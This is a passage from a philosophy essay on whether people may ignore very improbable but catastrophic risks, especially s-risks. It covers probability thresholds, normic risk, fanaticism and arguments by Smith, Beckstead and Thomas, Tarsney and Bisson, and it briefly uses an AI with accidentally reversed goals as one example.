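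Thorstad also warns that the move becomes more of a problem when people repeat it. If an s-risk depends on three doubtful assumptions, each with a probability of 1% given the ones before it, its probability falls to one in a million. Chappell answered that his numbers only illustrated how expected value works, and that he finds the Christmas carol future far less credible than the claims Thorstad criticises. Their disagreement over any particular risk is therefore about the evidence for it.

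#### Refusing to average

Another reply is that the person with two forecasts may have no basis for giving them equal weight, or any other exact weights. The philosopher James Joyce argues that someone with unspecific evidence should have a set of credences rather than a single one. Her credences might range from one in a billion to one in 100, with no weights for averaging them. A threshold of one in a million then doesn't settle whether she should ignore the risk, because her range extends to both sides of it. Moss's view would let her act on the lowest credence and ignore the risk, or act on the highest and take it seriously. The philosophers Adam Elga and Cian Dorr doubt that this position is stable, because any rule for making decisions with a range seems to end up using a single number from it.

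A range of credences makes little difference to someone who doesn't discount small probabilities, provided that the act can only help. Suppose a project would remove a tenth of an s-risk with 10²⁵ victims. With a credence of one in a billion in the s-risk, the project spares 10¹⁵ beings in expectation, and with a credence of 1 in 100 it spares 10²². An expected-value maximiser would support it at both ends of the range.

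If the project might also cause the s-risk, estimates of its expected effect can range from large harms to large benefits. One reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* argues that Chappell's reasoning fails in such cases. Suppose the expected effect could be anywhere from −100 to +100. A new consideration worth +1 moves the range to between −99 and +101, which still includes both large harms and large benefits. Giving a little weight to a hopeful model therefore may not settle whether to go ahead.

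### Normic risk

Martin Smith avoids the dispute about averaging by using an outcome's abnormality, rather than its probability, to decide whether people may ignore it. He compares driving to a pharmacy with holding a lottery in which one marked ticket condemns an innocent person to death. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than the drive, but most of us would make the drive and refuse to hold the lottery. Smith explains this by saying that a death on the drive would require something to go badly wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness. Nothing has to go wrong for the marked ticket to come up, since it is as normal a result as any other.

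An outcome's normic risk depends on how much special explanation it would need, given the evidence. Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for those that need none. The agent sets a maximum degree, removes the outcomes above it, and then proceeds as in naive discounting. The agent uses probabilities only to weight the outcomes that remain.

The degree of "A or B" is the lower of their two degrees, because explaining either would be enough. The degree of "A and B" is the degree of A plus whatever B adds once A is given. One advantage of these rules is that nobody can make a risk disappear by splitting it up. In Smith's example of drilling into a wall that might contain asbestos, if the release of asbestos is normal enough to count, then the release of at least one type, blue or brown, must be too.

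#### Farming and reversed values

Smith's examples don't include s-risks, but we can apply the rules to them. For factory farming to cause an s-risk on other planets, people must settle those planets and farm animals there on a vast scale. Factory farming is already common and profitable, so continuing it elsewhere would need little special explanation, perhaps less than stopping would. This s-risk is therefore abnormal mostly because it requires people to settle other planets.

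If we think a technological civilisation would normally spread, the s-risk has a degree near 0 and must count, even if its probability were one in a billion, a thousand times below the regulators' threshold. With 10²⁵ victims at stake, the expected number of victims would still be 10¹⁶. Someone who thinks settlement would require an extraordinary series of breakthroughs could ignore the s-risk even if its probability were one in a thousand.

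An AI with reversed values looks more abnormal. We would have to explain how its developers reversed the goal and why they kept training a system that behaved terribly from the start. Each of these adds to the abnormality, so a person might be allowed to ignore this outcome at a probability of 1 in 30,000 while having to count the farming outcome at 1 in a billion.

New evidence can change whether a risk may be ignored. Smith's reply to critics, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, considers someone who wonders whether he has early Lyme disease. With no symptoms and no known tick bite, he may ignore the possibility when booking a holiday. If he found a bite, his having the disease would need less explanation, and he might have to take it into account. The OpenAI bug is a little like a tick bite, because it shows that developers can reverse a model's goal by accident.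 Evidence that a laboratory leaves its training runs unsupervised would make the rest of the story less abnormal too.

Smith also discusses radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. A high level is abnormal in his sense if the particular materials have tested clean, but not if we know only that most materials release very little. By the same reasoning, developers might be able to ignore a reversal after testing their own system thoroughly, but not just because most AI systems have turned out fine.

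Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that the theory allows people to ignore extremely severe outcomes. Smith accepts this, arguing that a shopper choosing between two grocers shouldn't have to consider that one route brings a slightly higher chance of hitting a diplomat's car and indirectly starting a nuclear war. Like Nicholas Smith, he says only that people may ignore such outcomes, not that they must.

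#### Lotteries and roof supports

Smith's theory gives stranger results when an outcome really is random. If developers chose an AI's goal by lottery, the goal of simulating people alive today would be as normal as any other, and the theory would count it even at a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. Counting it would make no practical difference, because even with 10⁴³ victims, roughly the most that the settled galaxies could hold, the expected number of victims is only 10⁻¹⁷.

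A more serious problem comes from Smith's own example of a damaged building. Twenty supports hold up the roof, and it will collapse if any one of them fails. Builders have tested every support, so each failure would be abnormal. If each support has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. But the collapse is exactly as abnormal as the most normal single failure, so if a resident may ignore each failure, she may also ignore the collapse. Smith leaves this problem open.

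The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that there are many routes to an s-risk, and its argument has the same structure. Suppose there are a thousand independent routes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance that at least one leads to an s-risk is almost 10%, but under Smith's rule, anyone who may ignore each route may ignore them all.

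## Whether any probability threshold is rational

Tail discounting and Martin Smith's rule fail in different cases. Some philosophers think that any rule for ignoring improbable outcomes must fail in some case, because it has to treat some pair of almost identical risks in completely different ways.

### A thousand times worse and 1% less likely

Beckstead and Thomas make the argument with a sequence of risks. Their main example is the devil's offer of ever more happy years, but they point out that the argument also applies to suffering. Suppose the first risk is a 100% chance of one year of agony, the second is a 99% chance of 1,000 years, the third is a 98% chance of a million years, and so on. Each step multiplies the suffering by 1,000 and the probability by 0.99. The probability is about 1.006 in a million after 1,374 steps and about 0.996 in a million after one more.

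The argument assumes that every step makes the prospect worse, because the suffering grows a thousandfold while its probability hardly changes. It also assumes that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A. Together, these premises imply that a less than one-in-a-million chance of 10⁴¹²⁵ years of agony is worse than one year of agony for certain. With more steps, the argument reaches the same conclusion for any probability above zero, a view known as fanaticism.

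Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million has to reject the first premise at step 1,375. They count the suffering in full until then, but at that step they give no weight to a thousand times as much suffering. Choosing another threshold only changes the step at which this happens, to 917 for Buffon's threshold and 3,506 for Monton's.

Beckstead and Thomas call fanaticism "recklessness" and the refusal to accept one of the steps "timidity". They find both implausible for many kinds of good and harm, but think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about suffering, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. The remaining option is to deny transitivity. Each risk in the sequence could then be worse than the one before, even though the last is no worse than the first.

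A discounter could object that real harms can't grow like this. The galaxies that humanity might settle could hold about 10⁴³ minds, and starting with one victim and multiplying by a thousand at each step passes that number after 15 steps. But the argument also works with much smaller increases. Going from one victim to 10⁴³ in 1,375 steps requires only about 7.5% more victims at each step. The discounter would still have to say that, at one of these steps, 7.5% more victims can't make up for a 1% lower probability.

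Another possible reply is that when the suffering is already enormous, even a slight fall in its probability matters a great deal. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case that we can adapt to suffering. A machine has a 1.005 in a million chance of failing, and if it fails, 1,000 people suffer. A new machine is equally likely to fail, but if it does, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 people suffer and a 1% chance that 999 do. The new machine is clearly worse. With a threshold of one in a million, however, tail discounting removes nearly all the failures of both machines, including every case with 10,000 victims. What remains is a tiny chance of 1,000 victims for the old machine and the same tiny chance of 999 for the new one, so the new machine ranks as better. Under this rule, each of a thousand such replacements counts as an improvement, even though nearly every failure of the final machine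 has 10¹⁰⁰³ victims.

A threshold can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose there is a 0.99 in a million chance that 1,000 beings will suffer in a galaxy beyond our reach. One policy on Earth adds a 0.02 in a million chance that 1,000 beings suffer here, in circumstances where the distant beings are safe. A second policy adds a 0.99 in a million chance that a quadrillion beings suffer here, but only if the distant beings suffer too. The second policy could harm a trillion times as many beings and is about fifty times as likely to cause harm. Tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million still ranks the second policy higher, because all the suffering it adds falls within the worst millionth of outcomes, which is ignored. The first policy ranks lower because it raises the total chance of suffering to 1.01 in a million, just above the threshold.

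### Differences below the threshold

Most decision theorists accept some version of dominance, the principle that an option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in some cases. Naive discounting violates this principle. If two treaties are identical except that one carries a one-in-a-billion chance of making 10²⁵ beings suffer, a naive discounter with a threshold of one in a million has no preference between them. Monton therefore uses dominance to break ties. Tail discounting breaks ties by comparing the expected value of the ignored outcomes, which also works when neither option dominates.

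Barrington shows why dominance alone isn't enough with the example of a surgeon choosing between two brain implants for depression. Each works for half of patients, depending on their genes, and each has a 0.002 chance of paralysing the patient. The second implant would still cure a paralysed patient's depression, and the first would not. A surgeon who ignores the chance of paralysis rates the implants equally, and can't use dominance to break the tie, because the first implant works for some patients whom the second doesn't help.

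Discounters can also become indifferent to how likely a harm is. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician has an absolute duty not to kill patients but may ignore risks below one in 500,000. Her vaccine has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. She mixes in a chemical that turns it pink and raises that chance to one in a million. Both risks are below her threshold, so she has no reason to prefer the original vaccine.

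She could move her threshold between the two risks, to one in 50 million. But if a third, blue vaccine then arrives with a risk of one in a billion, she has to lower the threshold again to prefer it to the original. The original now violates her duty, so she would rather leave the patient unvaccinated than use it, although she preferred it to no vaccine before the blue one arrived.

The same problem arises with severity. Barrington describes a car with a device that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if the car hit somebody. A driver who ignores the chance of hitting anyone on the way to work is as willing to take this car as an ordinary one.

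Tail discounting gives the right answer in all these cases if the options are otherwise equal, but they rarely are. If the nuclear car is a minute faster, a driver who follows tail discounting will take it.

Ignoring a possibility can affect unrelated decisions too. One of Barrington's characters has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is home, but ignores the 1 in 365 chance that the housemate is there. A rich friend then offers him a billion dollars if the housemate is home, in return for a penny if not. Because the trumpeter treats that chance as zero, he has to turn down a bet worth over two million dollars on average.

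### What fanatics have to accept

Someone who rejects thresholds because of these cases and thinks suffering matters in proportion to its amount is left with fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) considers a choice between saving one life for certain and funding research on computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence, and Wilkinson is willing to fund it and let the person die.

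Fanatics can't easily limit themselves to finite stakes. If a tiny chance of enough finite suffering is worse than a certain atrocity, the same chance of infinite suffering must be worse still. A fanatic would therefore choose certain agony for 10²⁵ beings over a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite agony. Beckstead and Thomas point out that for any finite harm, some evidence short of proof could make it improbable enough for a fanatic to stop worrying, but a fanatic would stop worrying about an infinite harm only if it were certain not to happen.

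The possibility of infinite suffering is a serious problem for anyone who uses fanaticism to defend work on s-risks. An s-risk with 10²⁵ victims is finite, so a fanatic would have to neglect it for the slightest chance of preventing an eternal hell. Beckstead and Thomas think that infinitely good or bad outcomes might cancel out in ordinary choices, if each option is equally likely to lead to them. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the probabilities always matched exactly.

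Fanatics also violate a dominance principle. Suppose someone plays a version of the St. Petersburg game in which they toss a coin until it lands heads, then suffer for two years, doubled for every tails. The expected suffering is infinite, so an expected-value maximiser would rather accept a trillion years of suffering for certain. But the coin will eventually land heads and the suffering will be finite, so the maximiser must regard the gamble as worse than every outcome it could have.

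Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. For any harm, a fanatic can find a second harm so bad that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than the first for certain, then a third so bad that a 1/4 chance of it is worse than the second for certain, and so on without end. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of the second harm, a 1/4 chance of the third, and so on is again worse than each of its possible results.

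Discounters may not fully avoid the problem either. If they use the ignored outcomes to break ties, the same gamble can reappear among those outcomes. If they don't, they again have no preference between the two treaties. Beckstead and Thomas don't know whether a discounter can reasonably avoid both problems.

### Defences of a threshold

Monton's case for discounting, as Barrington retells it, involves someone with 1,000 days left to live. A version of the St. Petersburg game pays in days of life, starting at two, and stops after 999 tosses. Its expected value is 999 days, but if this person stakes 999 days on it, they have a 7/8 chance of being left with fewer than ten. Under naive discounting, the game is worth about 19 days with a threshold of one in a million, and about 50 with Monton's own threshold. Capping the value of life could also make the game unattractive, but Monton doesn't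 think extra days lose their value in this way.

Nicholas Smith defends discounting by arguing that we can't distinguish extremely small probabilities from zero. This is close to the epistemic defence of rounding down, and it does little to justify discounting in the sequence of risks, where the probabilities are given exactly. But Smith permits people to ignore small probabilities without requiring it, so on his view someone who counts every step makes no mistake.

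Keven Bisson, a doctoral student, gives a fuller defence in *In Defense of Timidity*, presented at McGill's *Work-in-Progress Session* in January 2024. Bisson argues that expected value is a good guide only when there are enough trials for gains and losses to average out. Bisson uses figures from Kosonen, on which a $4,000 donation could save a life or have a 1 in 125 trillion chance of preventing extinction by a pandemic. On average, donors would forgo saving 125 trillion lives before one of them prevented extinction.

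The number of trials can't be the whole explanation, though. Taking a single 10% chance of saving 1,000 people will probably save nobody, and there are no further trials to average out the loss. Most people would still choose it over saving one person for certain.

Bisson's more original proposal is a threshold that can move within a range. For example, it might normally be one in a trillion but could move anywhere between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion. If two similar risks fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the agent moves it slightly so that both count or neither does. This resolves the case of the policies that depended on a distant galaxy, because moving the threshold up to 1.02 in a million would put both policies below it, and the tie-breaker would then reject the one with a quadrillion victims.

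A movable threshold doesn't solve the problem raised by the sequence of risks. Within the range, the agent can keep lowering the threshold so that each step makes the prospect worse. But the threshold can't go below one in a quadrillion, the bottom of the range, so at the next step the agent again disregards a vast harm. Bisson could avoid this only by letting the threshold keep falling without limit, which would be the return to fanaticism that Cibinel warns of.

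Bisson also suggests replacing the sharp cut with a smooth curve, so that a risk gradually loses weight as its probability falls. Beckstead and Thomas write that smoothing the threshold wouldn't change their arguments. If the weight reaches zero at some probability, no amount of extra suffering can make up for the drop to that probability. If the weight never reaches zero and badness has no limit, enough extra suffering can always make up for a lower probability, and fanaticism returns.

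### A million small trades

Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism applies to small changes in risk as well as small probabilities. Suppose someone always prefers a guaranteed benefit to a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a disaster, however bad the disaster is. The future contains two million days of agony, and somebody is about to draw one of a million lottery tickets. This person is offered a trade that removes one day of agony for certain but adds 1,000,001 days if ticket number one is drawn. They accept it, then accept the same trade for each of the other tickets. Whichever ticket is drawn, the trades together remove 1,000,000 days of agony and add 1,000,001, leaving one more day than if the person had refused them all.

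A million trades remove a million days of agony. But whichever ticket comes up adds 1,000,001 days, so the future is certain to contain one more day of agony than it did at the start. The person preferred each new position to the one before, but must also prefer the first to the last, which is certain to be worse. Tarsney's proof assumes only that preferences shouldn't be circular, that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

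An agent who uses tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million avoids the circle by refusing the second trade. The agent ignores the first bad ticket, but two bad tickets together exceed the threshold, so the second counts in full. This makes tail discounting much less resistant to fanaticism than it looks. If a disaster already has a probability well above the threshold, the rule can require large sacrifices for tiny reductions in that probability, just as expected-value maximisation can.

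Tarsney also describes a rule, quantile discounting, under which a person would accept all million trades. The rule orders the possible outcomes of each of two options from worst to best and compares them position by position. If one option is better at nearly every position, the rule favors it, however much worse it is at the few that remain. But the rule leads to circular preferences. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the circle would take at least 10¹⁵ steps, so exploiting someone who followed the rule would be difficult, but Tarsney still considers the circularity a serious drawback.

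Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. Someone with no fixed preference about most of the trades could let each choice constrain the later ones, accepting 999,999 trades and refusing the last to avoid a certain loss. The result would still be bad, with a 999,999 in a million chance of two more days of agony than at the start and only a one in a million chance of far fewer. Tarsney allows that going this far might be unreasonable, but doesn't think it is obviously irrational.

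### Recent replies and s-risks

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends a similar middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks. Tarsney also argues that in real circumstances, any minimally rational view must very often rank options by expected value. People would keep some freedom in sufficiently extreme cases, but they couldn't dismiss a risk just because its probability is small.

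In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends fanaticism only for cases of rescue and says the argument is compatible with some forms of discounting. It is unclear how far the argument would apply to s-risks, since most of the possible victims don't exist yet.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) goes further in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, arguing that even people who doubt fanaticism should act on it. Suppose someone gives fanaticism a 1% chance of being true and weights moral theories by their probability, as an expected-value maximiser weights outcomes. If discounting is true, ignoring a remote s-risk has a limited benefit, but if fanaticism is true, the harm from ignoring it has no upper limit. A large enough s-risk therefore outweighs the benefit of ignoring it, even at 1%. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result but treat it as a puzzle about how to average over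 theories, and note that some approaches to moral uncertainty avoid it. The argument also needs a common scale for comparing the stakes under each theory, which a discounter may reject.

Someone who rejects every threshold can't ignore an s-risk just because it is improbable. They may still work on something else for other reasons, such as doubt that anyone can reduce the risk without also increasing it. Someone who accepts a threshold has to show that the s-risk lies below it. With a threshold of one in a million, they would have to argue that even the low end of Kokotajlo's range is too high an estimate, or that the threshold should apply to their own chance of making a difference.
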